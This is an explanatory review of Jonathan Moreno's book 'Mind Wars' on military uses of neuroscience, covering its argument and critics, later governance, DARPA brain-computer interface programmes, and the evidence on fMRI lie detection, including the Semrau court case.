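# Jonathan D. Moreno's "Mind Wars" (2012) on brain science and the military

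## The book, its 2012 revision and its argument

*Mind Wars: Brain Science and the Military in the 21st Century* is a book by the American bioethicist Jonathan D. Moreno about what US defence and intelligence agencies want from brain research. Bellevue Literary Press published it in 2012 as a revised edition of *Mind Wars: Brain Research and National Defense*, which Dana Press published in 2006. In about 200 pages, Moreno covers devices that connect brains to machines, lie detection, drugs for soldiers, and weapons meant to disable people without killing them. He thinks neuroscientists should keep working openly with the military and use their position to help decide what it may do with the results.

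Moreno is a philosopher and historian, and has never worked as a neuroscientist. According to the Center for American Progress' *Mind Wars* page, by 2012 he held a chair at the University of Pennsylvania and had been a senior staff member of three presidential advisory commissions. The page also lists him as a member of Barack Obama's transition team and of a Defense Intelligence Agency committee on disruptive technologies. He sat on the National Research Council panel that reviewed cognitive neuroscience for the same agency in 2008. His interest in the subject goes back further. *National Security, Neuroscience and Bioethics* (Burke, 2006), an interview with Moreno, recounts that when he was ten, two dozen people arrived at the sanatorium run by his father, a psychiatrist, who was to observe the effects of LSD on them.

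DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, sponsors much of the research in the book. It is the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research, most of which universities and companies carry out. The US government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. In the 2006 text, part of which Bellevue Literary Press has put online, Moreno gives its budget as around $3 billion and says that about 90 percent of its ideas fail. DARPA funded a mechanical elephant for the jungles of Vietnam, which failed, and the network that became the Internet. Its managers have to persuade the Pentagon that each project meets some military need, however remote, so Moreno infers from a project's funding that somebody in the military wanted what it might lead to. With a failure rate that high, this method is much better at finding out what the military wants than what it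 will get. He first described the idea in *DARPA on Your Mind* (Moreno, 2004), a magazine article whose title he reused for his opening chapter.

Most of this research also has civilian uses, hence the term "dual use". Tennison, Moreno and Giordano's *Security threats versus aggregated truths* (about 2017) distinguishes two senses of the term: a technology may serve good or bad ends, or military and civilian ones. Moreno usually means the second. In a 2006 article he imagined a device that monitors a pilot's brain for information overload. An officer could use it to reduce the data reaching the cockpit, and a nurse could use the same device to check on a brain-injured patient at home. The Internet passed from the military to civilians, but in neuroscience, according to Tennison and Moreno's *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (2012), civilian research is ahead and the military is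 trying to adopt what it can.

The book has eight chapters. The first is on DARPA, and the next three are "Of Machines and Men", "Mind Games" and "How to Think About the Brain". Three more cover brain reading, making better soldiers and nonlethal weapons. Moreno raises ethical questions throughout but leaves most of the policy argument to the last chapter, "Toward an Ethics of Neurosecurity". Neurosecurity is his word for the security and policy questions that brain science raises.

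### What changed after 2006

Moreno told readers of The Scientist in November 2012 that the first edition's reception had justified an update and that, surprisingly, his was still the only book on the topic. The publisher lists new material on deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain; neurohormones, which include oxytocin; and "enhanced interrogation", the Bush administration's name for the harsh methods its interrogators used on terrorism suspects.

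Jeffrey Kaye, a blogger who reviewed the revision in *FDL Book Salon Welcomes Jonathan Moreno, Mind Wars*, called it "substantively the same" as the first edition, with updates in a number of places. His example is the Pentagon's research and development budget. In 2006 Moreno put the official budget at around $68 billion and the secret budget at at least another $6 billion. The 2012 figures are $80 billion and $8 billion. Nobody had measured the one-third rise in secret research that Kaye inferred from these figures. Moreno had reached the 2006 figure for secret research by taking press estimates of the whole secret budget and assuming that research made up the same share of it as of the open one, and he warned that the result was "highly speculative".

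The revised edition gives a firmer number on page 53, which Tennison and colleagues cite for the security scholar Margaret Kosal's estimate that DARPA was funding at least $240 million of cognitive neuroscience by fiscal year 2011. Tennison and Moreno give about the same amount for DARPA in their March 2012 article, and add $55 million for the Army, $34 million for the Navy and $24 million for the Air Force. The total of roughly $350 million made the Pentagon a large funder by the standards of neuroscience, though it was less than half of one percent of the $80 billion.

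The publisher's online excerpt still includes the $68 billion figure and still describes Moreno as director of the bioethics centre at the University of Virginia, so the text dates from 2006 and doesn't help in comparing the editions.

Reviews were mostly favorable. The Guardian called Moreno an "excellent and authoritative guide" to DARPA's projects, and the Journal of the American Medical Association described the book as the first word on its subject, though not the last. Both comments come from praise the publisher chose to reprint. William Morgan, an Air Force lieutenant who reviewed the 2012 edition for Air University, recommended it to almost anyone concerned with future warfare. He also found it slow in places and noted that Moreno offers "broad solutions" and leaves many of the hard questions to the reader.

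### The case for staying involved

Moreno starts from the claim that armies and intelligence services will use neuroscience whatever neuroscientists think about it. He wrote in 2006 that all warfare happens in a sense "between our ears", because an army is defeated once it believes it is. A country that opened a "neurotechnology gap" over its rivals could therefore dominate the century. Agencies can also use discoveries they did not fund. *The Role of Brain Research in National Defense*, his 2006 article for the Center for American Progress, points out that a scientist may see only a narrow research question where an agency sees part of a larger pattern, and that agencies can adapt civilian results afterwards.

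If that is right, a neuroscientist cannot avoid involvement in war by choosing a harmless topic. Stopping research on soldiers' brains could also deprive patients of treatments for Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. Moreno told Burke that this makes the subject much harder to discuss than nuclear or biological weapons.

Moreno's argument depends mostly on his prediction, in the same interview, that if universities turned defence money away, the government would do the research "on its own, and secretly". He wanted "continued and even increased funding for DARPA" and thought any other course would be bad for democracy. He and Michael Tennison made the same point in 2012, writing that cutting public science off from national security may only push the same research underground, where the public cannot hold anyone accountable for it.

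The history Moreno tells gives mixed support to the prediction that a university boycott would drive military research into secrecy. In the 1950s the CIA set up a front organisation, the Society for the Study of Human Ecology, to pay for experiments on hallucinogens and "brainwashing". The scientists who took its grants never knew where the money came from. The CIA hid its role even though no university boycott had forced it to. Open ties between universities and the Pentagon usefully keep DARPA's unclassified work in view, but they do little to expose an agency that prefers secrecy from the start.

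Moreno concludes that scientists should stay involved and help write the rules. His model is the nuclear physicists who helped create the atomic bomb and later contributed to the test-ban treaties of the 1960s and the arms reductions of the 1980s. He made two concrete proposals, which both appear in his articles from that time.

In 2006 Moreno called for a National Science Advisory Board for Neurosecurity, modeled on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government had established in 2004 within the National Institutes of Health. The biosecurity board brings in experts from outside government to advise all cabinet departments on how others might misuse new biology. Moreno's board would have done the same for brain research, advising the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security among others, and would have brought the separate branches of neuroscience together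 to discuss policy. It would have had only advisory powers.

Moreno's other, more ambitious proposal was for international conventions limiting the use of neuroscience in conflict. In The Scientist in 2012, he urged neuroscientists to help draw them up. He noted that existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons already covered some drugs and that human rights law forbade many abuses in general terms, but that nobody had yet thought through the consequences of combining neuroscience with drones and cyber technology. Because states can take decades to agree on anything binding, he wanted them to start at once.

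### The critics

In 2010 Curtis Bell, an emeritus scientist at Oregon Health and Science University, circulated a pledge among his colleagues. According to Darnovsky (2010), in *Socially Responsible Science*, signers would learn which applications of neuroscience might "violate basic human rights or international law" and would "refuse to knowingly participate" in developing them. Choccy (2010), in *Neuroscience and war*, reported that the pledge singled out torture, coercive interrogation and aggressive war. Four hundred American psychologists had already withheld their dues in 2008 because their association had not condemned all forms of torture, and a network of anthropologists had written a pledge against assisting US forces in combat. Choccy, writing from the left, supported Bell's aims but expected little from signatures unless scientists withdrew their labour.

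Moreno answered in The Scientist that researchers often cannot tell who is really paying them, as the CIA's front organisation showed. He added that many would not agree that security work is wrong, and some regard it as patriotic. He also argued that a neuroscientist who worried about every unpredictable use would have to refuse all money from certain agencies. These are good replies to a pledge never to touch anything of interest to the security establishment, which is how Moreno described the idea. They are weaker against Bell's version, which covers only a short list of uses and only what a scientist knowingly does. Moreno later came close to Bell's position. In *Ethical considerations on the complicity of psychologists and scientists in torture* (2019), Evans, Sisti and Moreno argued that the usual defences of doctors who assist in torture fail for psychologists and neuroscientists,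 and advised professional associations on how to resist such complicity.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson agreed with much of the book but drew a darker lesson from it. In *The militarization of neuroscience*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gusterson (2007) praised Moreno for raising the matter while public discussion could still redirect the science. The article opens with a comparison to the atomic bomb. A few Manhattan Project physicists discussed what they were building, and a few others signed a report against dropping the bomb on cities without a demonstration first. Neither effort had any visible effect. This example counts against Moreno's hopes, which rest on insiders speaking up.

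In a related remark, Gusterson said that most rational people would prefer a world without military neuroscience, but that some people in the Pentagon find it "too delicious to ignore". Tennison and Moreno granted that many would agree, but replied that dual use makes such a world unlikely. This is hard to dispute as a point about research, because nobody can abolish the parts of neuroscience that an army might find useful. But states can still ban particular weapons while leaving the underlying science alone, as they did with germ weapons, and Moreno assumes this in his own call for conventions.

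John Horgan, a science journalist, recommended the first edition in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists don't believe in souls* but objected to the military funding that Moreno wanted to keep. He asked whether militarised neuroscience would make the world safer or start an arms race, and how people outside the United States would see it. He also asked whether scientists who privately thought the bionic soldier a fantasy should be taking the money. Neuroscience's dependence on military funding, which bothered him, soon grew. Horgan reported in *Why You Should Care about Pentagon Funding of Obama's BRAIN Initiative* that DARPA put up $50 million of the first $110 million for this national programme to develop tools for studying the brain. That was the largest share, ahead of the National Institutes of Health, so scientists who refused Pentagon money would be refusing the programme's main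 source of funding.

In *A neuroskeptic's guide to neuroethics and national security* (2010), Jonathan Marks argued that the closeness between neuroscientists and security officials was itself a danger, and warned of a "mutual enchantment" between them. Brain images and neuroscientific explanations persuade people more than they should, and the "war on terror" had already produced abuses of medicine, psychology, the polygraph and satellite imagery. Marks saw no reason to expect that neuroscience would be treated any better. He called for an urgent re-evaluation of the whole field of national security neuroscience as part of a wider public debate.

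Lowenberg, Simon and colleagues at Stanford replied to Marks in the same journal with *Misuse Made Plain* (2010), objecting that he had shown how persuasive the new tools would be without asking whether their results would be right. They defined proper use as applying reasonably safe and effective technology, backed by valid research, to a legitimate end. What counts as valid enough depends on the setting. Most American courts exclude polygraph results, yet police use the machine in investigations and few people call that misuse. The correction is fair, but Lowenberg and colleagues also conceded that security uses are often classified, which shuts out public debate and may leave them more open to misuse. This is close to what worried Marks. Moreno shared part of the worry, writing with Tennison in 2012 that agencies might deploy overhyped tools before anyone had properly validated them. He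 still trusted contact between the two communities to correct the problem, whereas Marks thought contact helped to cause it.

Richard Thieme criticized the book's evidence in *A Review of Mind Wars* (2007). He asked why a professor with an endowed chair needed to write "I am no loose cannon" in his introduction, and answered that Moreno depends on access and keeps it by sounding respectable. Many of Moreno's sources are unnamed, and many scientists "clammed up" when he asked about their work, so readers cannot check what he was told or know what he missed.

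Moreno describes in the book a phone call from a woman who believed she was the victim of a government experiment, and says he thinks such people are misguided. Thieme asked what Moreno would have thought of the victims of MKULTRA, the CIA programme that tested drugs, electric shock and sensory deprivation on people without their consent, if he had met them before the records came out. Thieme suggested that a reasonable man of the establishment would have called them deluded too. The records survived because, when the CIA's director ordered the files destroyed in 1973, the people carrying out the order overlooked some boxes of financial papers.

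The point is strong, but Thieme pushes it too far when he treats it as a reason to take today's claims of voices and beams more seriously. The fact that the CIA once lied does not make any particular claim true. Moreno also admitted that he could not see everything, that his secret-budget figures were guesses, and that neuroscientists disliked talking to him on the record. Thieme's criticism is more effective against a later argument by Moreno and Tennison, who took the fact that all their material was public as a sign that open discussion of military neuroscience is possible. But a survey of public sources can only find public material, however much else exists.

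In *Mind wars*, a write-up for Practical Ethics of a lecture by Moreno, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg asked whether anyone should want a more capable military, a question other critics had mostly not addressed. He argued that decent states might use one well, but nobody can invent a technology that only decent states can use. Wars and mass killings by governments are the worst disasters people have caused, he wrote, and a war between two very powerful forces could threaten the whole species. He acknowledged that neurotechnology aims more at better coordination and judgement than at greater killing power, which may make it a better kind of military development than weapons of mass destruction. But he thought bystanders would benefit from a clash between smart armies only if good values directed the intelligence.

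Moreno does not fully answer this in his articles. He assumes that the United States needs military superiority and that science provides it, and asks how to pursue it ethically. Readers who reject that premise will find the rest of his case much less persuasive, and even those who accept it may share Kaye's doubt that a few bioethicists can withstand the political and economic forces behind military research.

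### What became of the two proposals

There is no public sign that any US administration created the neurosecurity board. In about 2017, Tennison and colleagues, including Moreno, were still asking which agency or organisation should do the job. A National Research Council committee had recommended in 2014 that agencies screen proposed research for ethical problems, review doubtful cases further, monitor projects and correct them midway, involve the public, and periodically re-examine the process, but no organisation had a duty to carry out this procedure.

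International governance has advanced further, though it mostly leaves out the military. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It is non-binding guidance that states can use as a basis for national policy (UN News, 2025). In January 2026 three national commissions for UNESCO produced a guide to the Recommendation. The guide lists the promotion of "peaceful use" among the Recommendation's main features and has sections on medicine, consumer products, the workplace and children, but none on armed forces. When the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) announced the guide, it mentioned military and security settings only in a list of possible misuses.

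UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), the record of a conference that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held in Geneva, concludes that governance efforts so far have not considered military applications of neurotechnology or their risks. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons help in part. They define what they ban by purpose, so they cover a new drug or toxin meant to harm an enemy's brain even if it was unknown when states signed. Headsets, implants and stimulators are neither chemicals nor germs, and Tennison and colleagues describe them as outside those treaties. For devices, UNIDIR points to the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each party to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful. Each state does its own checking, and the United States has never ratified the protocol.

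UNIDIR describes military neurotechnology as still largely confined to laboratories and limited tests, and sees this as a chance to set rules early, much as Moreno did in 2012. Chile acted early, becoming in 2021 the first country to protect "neurorights" in its constitution, but critics have since complained that terms such as "mental integrity" are too vague for courts to apply. Anyone who drafts a convention on military neuroscience now will have the same difficulty, and the states that hold the relevant facts also have reasons to keep them secret.

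## Controlling machines with brain signals

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. *Mind Wars* introduces the idea at the very start, and the excerpt on the Bellevue Literary Press website opens with DARPA's strategic plan of February 2003, which described soldiers using "the power of their thoughts to do things at great distances". Since then, paralysed volunteers have used BCIs to move cursors and robot arms, and one man uses a BCI every day to talk. Apparently no army has used the technology in combat. Most of what BCIs do well still requires brain surgery, which a patient may accept but a healthy soldier has little reason to undergo.

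### How a brain–computer interface works

Nerve cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. In the motor cortex, the area that directs movement, the pattern of pulses changes with the movement a person is trying to make. A spinal injury stops the signals from reaching the muscles but leaves much of this pattern intact, so the signals can still control a machine.

The first step is to record the pulses. A surgeon can insert fine electrodes into the cortex, where each records from one cell or a few neighbouring cells. Other implants lie on the surface of the brain or inside one of its veins. Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids surgery by recording from electrodes on the scalp.

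Software then has to decode the recording. To train it, the user attempts a series of known movements, such as pushing a cursor left or right, while the computer stores the signals that go with each. A simple decoder gives every recorded cell a weight for each direction. For each direction, it multiplies each cell's current firing rate by its weight, adds up the results, and treats the total as the speed at which the user wants to move that way. It repeats this many times a second and sends the result to the cursor or robot arm. The user watches what happens and adjusts. Some systems also stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch, so that the user can feel what a robot hand is holding.

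An electrode inside the cortex can distinguish the signals of neighbouring cells, while one on the scalp picks up the combined signal of a great many. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* explains that signals scatter and weaken as they pass through brain tissue, skull and skin. Scalp recording (EEG) can show that a person has noticed something or is concentrating hard, but it loses most of the detail that distinguishes one finger movement or speech sound from another. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity more precisely, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag seconds behind the activity of the cells.

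Implants carry medical risks, and doctors still know little about how large these are. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) lists neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, side effects of stimulation, and changes in the devices. Users can also lose an ability they have come to depend on if an implant stops working. The groups studied are small and sometimes overlap, and few studies have followed people for long, so Tu advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe. The connection may not last even if the operation succeeds. The body's immune response can degrade the electrodes, and Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* (2025) reports that some electrode threads slipped out of place in the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company.

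### The evidence behind the robot army

In his 2004 magazine article, Moreno described a DARPA programme in which a monkey moved a robot arm in another room using only signals from its brain. *Be All You Can Be*, a chapter by the journalist Joel Garreau, describes a monkey named Belle who had learned to play a game with a joystick. When researchers disconnected the joystick, she kept playing, and two robot arms, one in North Carolina and one in New England, copied the movements her own arm would have made. In 2003, a team at Duke University reported that the principle also held in people, after testing patients who were awake during brain surgery.

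In 2012, Tennison and Moreno mentioned a monkey that had controlled a walking robot on the other side of the world in 2007. They also credited BrainGate, an American research project that places electrodes in the motor cortex of paralysed people, with 1,000 days of "continuous" cursor control. The study behind this claim showed only that one paralysed volunteer could move a cursor and click 1,000 days after her operation. This is good evidence that the electrodes can last, but it doesn't mean she had used them throughout.

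The book also covers DARPA's Revolutionizing Prosthetics programme. According to Kaye's review, *FDL Book Salon Welcomes Jonathan Moreno, Mind Wars*, Moreno quotes its goal as a brain-controlled arm with "function almost identical to a natural limb", including a sense of touch. The programme was for wounded service members, but Morgan, reviewing the book for Air University, wondered what would happen if artificial limbs became better than real ones. He mentioned reports that soldiers with damaged limbs had asked surgeons to amputate so they could return to full duty with a prosthesis.

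Moreno combined these results in what he called a "science fiction scenario". Kaye quotes his description of an army of robots that move almost as precisely as human soldiers, each controlled by a person hundreds or thousands of miles away. The robots might respond to an operator's intentions before the operator acted on them. Moreno wrote that "some of the technical requirements" for this "soldier-extender" army were "literally, within reach". In their article of the same year, he and Tennison found it easy to imagine that ground troops would become obsolete.

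He was right about some of the requirements, but the experiments had met only the easier ones. Once a computer has turned brain signals into numbers, it can send them to Japan as easily as to the next room, so the long distances in the monkey experiments prove little about control. A robot soldier would have to run, aim, climb and keep its balance, and controlling it would take far more commands than moving a cursor. The operator would also need an implant, unless someone found a way to record equally good signals from outside the skull.

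### Monitoring healthy personnel

Two DARPA programmes in the book's period avoided this problem because they needed much less from the brain signal. They monitored healthy people who were not trying to control anything.

The Augmented Cognition programme aimed to adapt equipment to the state of the person using it. In its "cognitive cockpit", a computer would monitor a pilot's brain activity, send each message through whichever sense was least busy, put urgent information first and remove distractions. By 2012, Tennison and Moreno wrote, DARPA seemed to have dropped the programme's name and funding, though the idea survived in other projects. RAND's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 assessment for the US military, still listed monitoring a soldier's workload as a possible future use of the technology. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from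 the UN's disarmament research institute, described brain imaging for this purpose as expensive and hard to carry.

The other programme, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, reached field tests. DARPA launched it in 2008 to help soldiers spot distant people and vehicles. It relied on the P300, an EEG response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something meaningful, and which other researchers have tried to use to test for hidden knowledge. Tennison and Moreno call the device portable binoculars, and HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) describes a head-worn version. The system in DARPA's final results was bulkier, with a 120-megapixel camera on a tripod, a computer and an EEG cap.

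The camera covered a 120-degree field of view, and software picked out possible threats. Many of these were false alarms, so a person wearing the cap viewed the selected images at about ten a second. Because that is too fast to press a button for each one, the computer used the P300 to identify which images had caught the viewer's attention.

According to DARPA's announcement, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), the software alone raised false alarms on 810 of 2,304 events an hour, or 35 percent. Adding the person with the cap cut this to five, or 0.2 percent, and the system still recognised 91 percent of the targets. With a commercial radar as well, it found all of them. DARPA said that soldiers with existing equipment missed at least 47 percent.

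These impressive numbers come from easier conditions than those on a battlefield. According to MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012), participants reviewed footage that DARPA had already shot at military test sites. The figures also compare the software alone with the software plus a person in a cap, so they don't separate the value of the EEG from that of having a human look at the pictures. Devi Parikh, a computer vision researcher outside the project, told the magazine that P300 signals might vary so much between people that each user would need training or individual processing, which would make the system harder to deploy widely.

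In 2012 DARPA was handing the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab. The Army does not appear to have issued it to soldiers since.

### Arms, aircraft and speech

Brain implants advanced quickly in the years around the book's publication. In May 2012 the BrainGate team reported that two people paralysed by strokes had used robot arms to reach for and grasp objects. One of them used an arm to lift a bottle of coffee and drink from it. At the end of that year a DARPA-funded team in Pittsburgh described a paralysed woman who could move a robot arm in three directions, turn its wrist three ways, and open and close its hand. She later used the same implants to fly an F-35 fighter in a simulator, the closest anyone has publicly come to the remote warfare in DARPA's 2003 plan.

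In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of the DEKA arm, the first arm from DARPA's programme to reach the market. Amputees can control it without a brain implant, with electrical signals from their remaining muscles and with sensors on their feet. DARPA had built a much better artificial arm, but for most amputees it was simpler to control it with their muscles than with brain signals.

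The greatest progress since then has been in speech. In July 2023, a team at the University of California, Davis, gave an implant to Casey Harrell, who has the degenerative nerve disease ALS. As he tries to talk, electrodes pick up activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and software translates it into phonemes, the sounds that make up words. He can correct the text with an eye tracker before a synthetic copy of his old voice reads it aloud. Earlier speech decoders had worked in the laboratory, but this study tested one in the user's home, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the device remained 99% accurate over two years of daily use without researchers present, and that Harrell works full time. BrainGate has also moved beyond cursor control.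 Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes two participants who type by attempting to move their fingers on an imagined keyboard.

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) still have very few users. In a review, Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 volunteers in BCI trials from 1998 to the end of 2023. In MIT Technology Review's *Brain-computer interface trials are taking off* (2026), the Dutch researcher Mariska Vansteensel put the number of people with implants at around 150. Some ALS patients have lost the use of devices that worked at first, and nobody yet knows why.

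Companies now drive much of the growth. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* reported that in 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted BCI for commercial use. The device, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, is for people with partial spinal cord injuries. In the United States, Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared it to start a pivotal trial, the large study that usually comes before an application to sell a device. By then more than 30 people had taken part in its research, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Paradromics, a competitor, has begun a trial of speech and computer control that will follow its first participant for six years. All these devices are for people with severe disabilities, who may gain a great deal from the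 operation.

### The search for an interface without surgery

DARPA said in *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) that the risks of surgery had so far limited its implants to volunteers with a clinical need, and that able-bodied troops would need an alternative to surgery. It had announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, in 2018 to develop one. N3 funded six teams to build wearable devices that could both read from the brain and write to it. DARPA hoped that soldiers would eventually use them to direct swarms of drones or run cyber defences, then take the headset off after the mission.

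The target was a device that could read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in 50 milliseconds, with each channel covering an area less than a millimetre across. Four teams tried to do this entirely from outside the body, using combinations of light, ultrasound, and electric and magnetic fields. The other two planned to deliver tiny particles or genetic changes to the brain without surgery, to make its cells easier to read or stimulate.

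IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* describes a contest with animal tests in the second phase and human tests in the third. Battelle (2020), an Ohio research organisation working on magnetic particles, announced that it had reached the second phase. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had planned to finish with people controlling a prosthetic limb, then a drone swarm, and then a system in a real cyber defence exercise.

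The laboratory eventually announced a much earlier step. When nerve cells fire, the tissue around them moves by some tens of nanometres, less than a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Its 2024 press release, *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*, describes a laser system that can detect this movement. David Blodgett, who led the work, said that a BCI without surgery needed both a useful signal and a way to record it through the scalp and skull. His team had set out to find the signal.

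DARPA has since made progress on the second. N3 is over, but DARPA's *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026) reports that a later optical system used a fibre on the scalp to detect a small group of neurons firing in the human cortex. If that result holds up, it removes what looked like the most serious physical obstacle. The system still has only one channel, though, and DARPA says it produces data faster than ordinary computers can handle. Firefox, the new programme, would spend 36 months on ways to scan several brain regions and process the data. Its plan covers only reading from the brain, so even success would leave N3's goal of writing to it unmet.

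### Military interest and the rise of drones

The United States and China are among the largest spenders on national brain research projects, and The Cipher Brief expects their military rivalry to extend to BCIs. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that military research institutions in both countries have benefited from these projects. There is much less public evidence about particular Chinese military programmes than about DARPA, which publishes its technical targets. The approval of Neuracle's implant for patients adds little evidence about those programmes. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider controlling uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable military uses of BCIs.

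Moreno had the same use in mind when he wrote in 2004 that a soldier could "stay at a safe distance while controlling a drone". *Military Mind Wars* (Moreno, 2012) lists better drones first among the things neuroscience could offer the military. But operators already controlled drones by hand from a safe distance, and his 2004 article notes that the United States had flown drones in Afghanistan.

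Remote warfare probably grew without BCIs largely because drone operators already had good controls. A joystick or touchscreen is cheap and precise, and anyone can use one after some practice, whereas Harrell without an implant can only communicate slowly with his eyes or in barely intelligible speech. In demonstrations, healthy people have steered several drones at once with brain signals, but an army would have no reason to buy a BCI until it did this better than hand controls.

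Software now also does some of the work that Moreno assigned to the distant operator. A drone that can hold its course or follow a target by itself needs fewer commands, so a faster way to issue them is less useful. DARPA's reasons for wanting a BCI have changed accordingly. Al Emondi, who managed N3, worried that autonomous machines and cyber attacks would make battles too fast for people to follow, and wanted an interface that would keep commanders "meaningfully involved". This is harder than moving a robot's arm, because a commander who can issue orders instantly still has to understand what dozens of machines are doing.

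## Lie detection and drugs in interrogation

In 2011 Moreno told The Daily Pennsylvanian that "more of the brain is active" during a lie than during a truthful answer, so a scan could distinguish the two if the person cooperated. Security agencies wanted a test that would expose a liar or a drug that would make a prisoner talk, but they have neither yet, and US agencies still rely on the polygraph.

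### Why the polygraph fails

A polygraph records a person's sweating, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing while an examiner asks questions. The examiner usually compares reactions to questions about the offence with reactions to other uncomfortable questions, and treats a stronger reaction to the questions about the offence as a sign of lying.

No bodily reaction is specific to lying. As Tennison and Moreno explain, the polygraph detects stress, and the examiner must infer deception from that. An innocent person who is frightened of being accused can therefore fail. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (2026) still lists this weakness. A liar can pass by staying calm, or by doing something stressful during the comparison questions, such as biting the tongue. The polygraph does perform better than chance, and people without equipment recognise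 lies only about 54 percent of the time.

The errors do the most damage when an agency tests many people to find a few liars. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees are lying, and that a test is right 90 percent of the time for liars and truthful people alike. It flags 9 of the 10 liars and misses one, but it also flags 999 of the 9,990 truthful employees. Fewer than 1 percent of the people it flags are lying. A brain scan would have to be far more accurate than this to be worth using for screening.

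### Comparing lies with truth in a scanner

Researchers turned to fMRI because lying seems to take extra mental work. A liar has to remember the true answer, hold it back and give another one. In the scanner, a volunteer answers questions by pressing buttons, lying on some and telling the truth on others. Software measures how much the blood-oxygen signal changes in each brain region, and researchers train a statistical model to identify the pattern that goes with lies. They can then apply the model to new answers.

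DARPA helped pay for the first study to measure how well fMRI lie detection works on single answers. Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, recruited 26 male students and gave each an envelope with $20 and two playing cards, the five of clubs and the seven of spades. Each student had to admit having one card and deny having the other, and was told he could keep the money only if he successfully hid the second card. During a 14-minute scan, each card appeared 24 times among many others.

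The model classified 78 percent of the answers correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers tested it on four more students, it classified 76.5 percent correctly. It detected 69 percent of those students' lies and misclassified 16 percent of their true answers as lies.

The results don't support Moreno's simple claim that the brain is more active when lying than when telling the truth. Langleben and colleagues designed the task so that both cards would attract equal attention, and no region was significantly more active during lies, while several were more active during true answers. Brain activity still differed enough for the model to help distinguish the two, but part of what earlier studies had attributed to lying was probably attention to an important card. The researchers thought the method might serve as "a confirmatory test rather than a screening device".

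The students were also following instructions to lie about a playing card. A prisoner chooses whether to lie, has far more at stake and may have rehearsed a story for years. A National Research Council panel that included Moreno warned in 2008 that brain measurements, like polygraph measurements, do not directly reveal psychological states. It still recommended research that combined several kinds of measurement. Repeated scans of the same person may also differ. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (2021) cites an average reliability of 0.397 for fMRI during mental tasks, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

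People can also beat the scanner on purpose. *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2010) tested whether fMRI could detect people concealing knowledge of a date that mattered to them, and it detected all of them. The researchers then taught them to make tiny finger or toe movements when certain unimportant dates appeared, which made those dates meaningful too, and accuracy fell to 33 percent. Ganis later tried mental tricks, such as linking the unimportant items to personal memories, which cut accuracy by 20 percent, according to Inverse's *2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie Detector Test*. He told the magazine that fMRI was not reliably better than measuring sweat.

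### The companies and the Semrau case

Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, started selling fMRI lie detection well before anyone had settled these problems. Steven Laken had founded Cephos in Massachusetts in 2004. The Carnegie Council reported that No Lie MRI claimed 90 percent accuracy and promised 99 percent once it finished developing its product. No Lie MRI advertised to the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. In *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, Simpson (2008) asked whether laboratory results would hold up outside the laboratory.

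Cephos provided the evidence in the first American criminal case to decide whether a jury could hear such a test. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran two companies providing psychiatric care in nursing homes, was accused of overcharging public health insurance. He said he had made honest mistakes, and Laken offered to test him for free. According to Judge Jane Stranch's ruling for the appeals court, *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), Laken scanned Semrau twice on one morning, with separate sets of questions. The first scan showed him as "not deceptive" and the second as "being deceptive". Laken blamed tiredness, rewrote the second set of questions and scanned him again two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

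Laken's own testimony badly weakened the case for the method. His studies had reported accuracy between 86 and 97 percent, except for one on a mock crime, where it was only 71 percent. He said the technique had "a huge false positive problem", because it classed 60 to 70 percent of truthful people as liars. At that rate, it would flag 6,000 to 7,000 innocent employees in the workplace example above. He also agreed that the scan could judge Semrau's answers only as a whole, so Semrau might have lied on some of the questions that mattered most.

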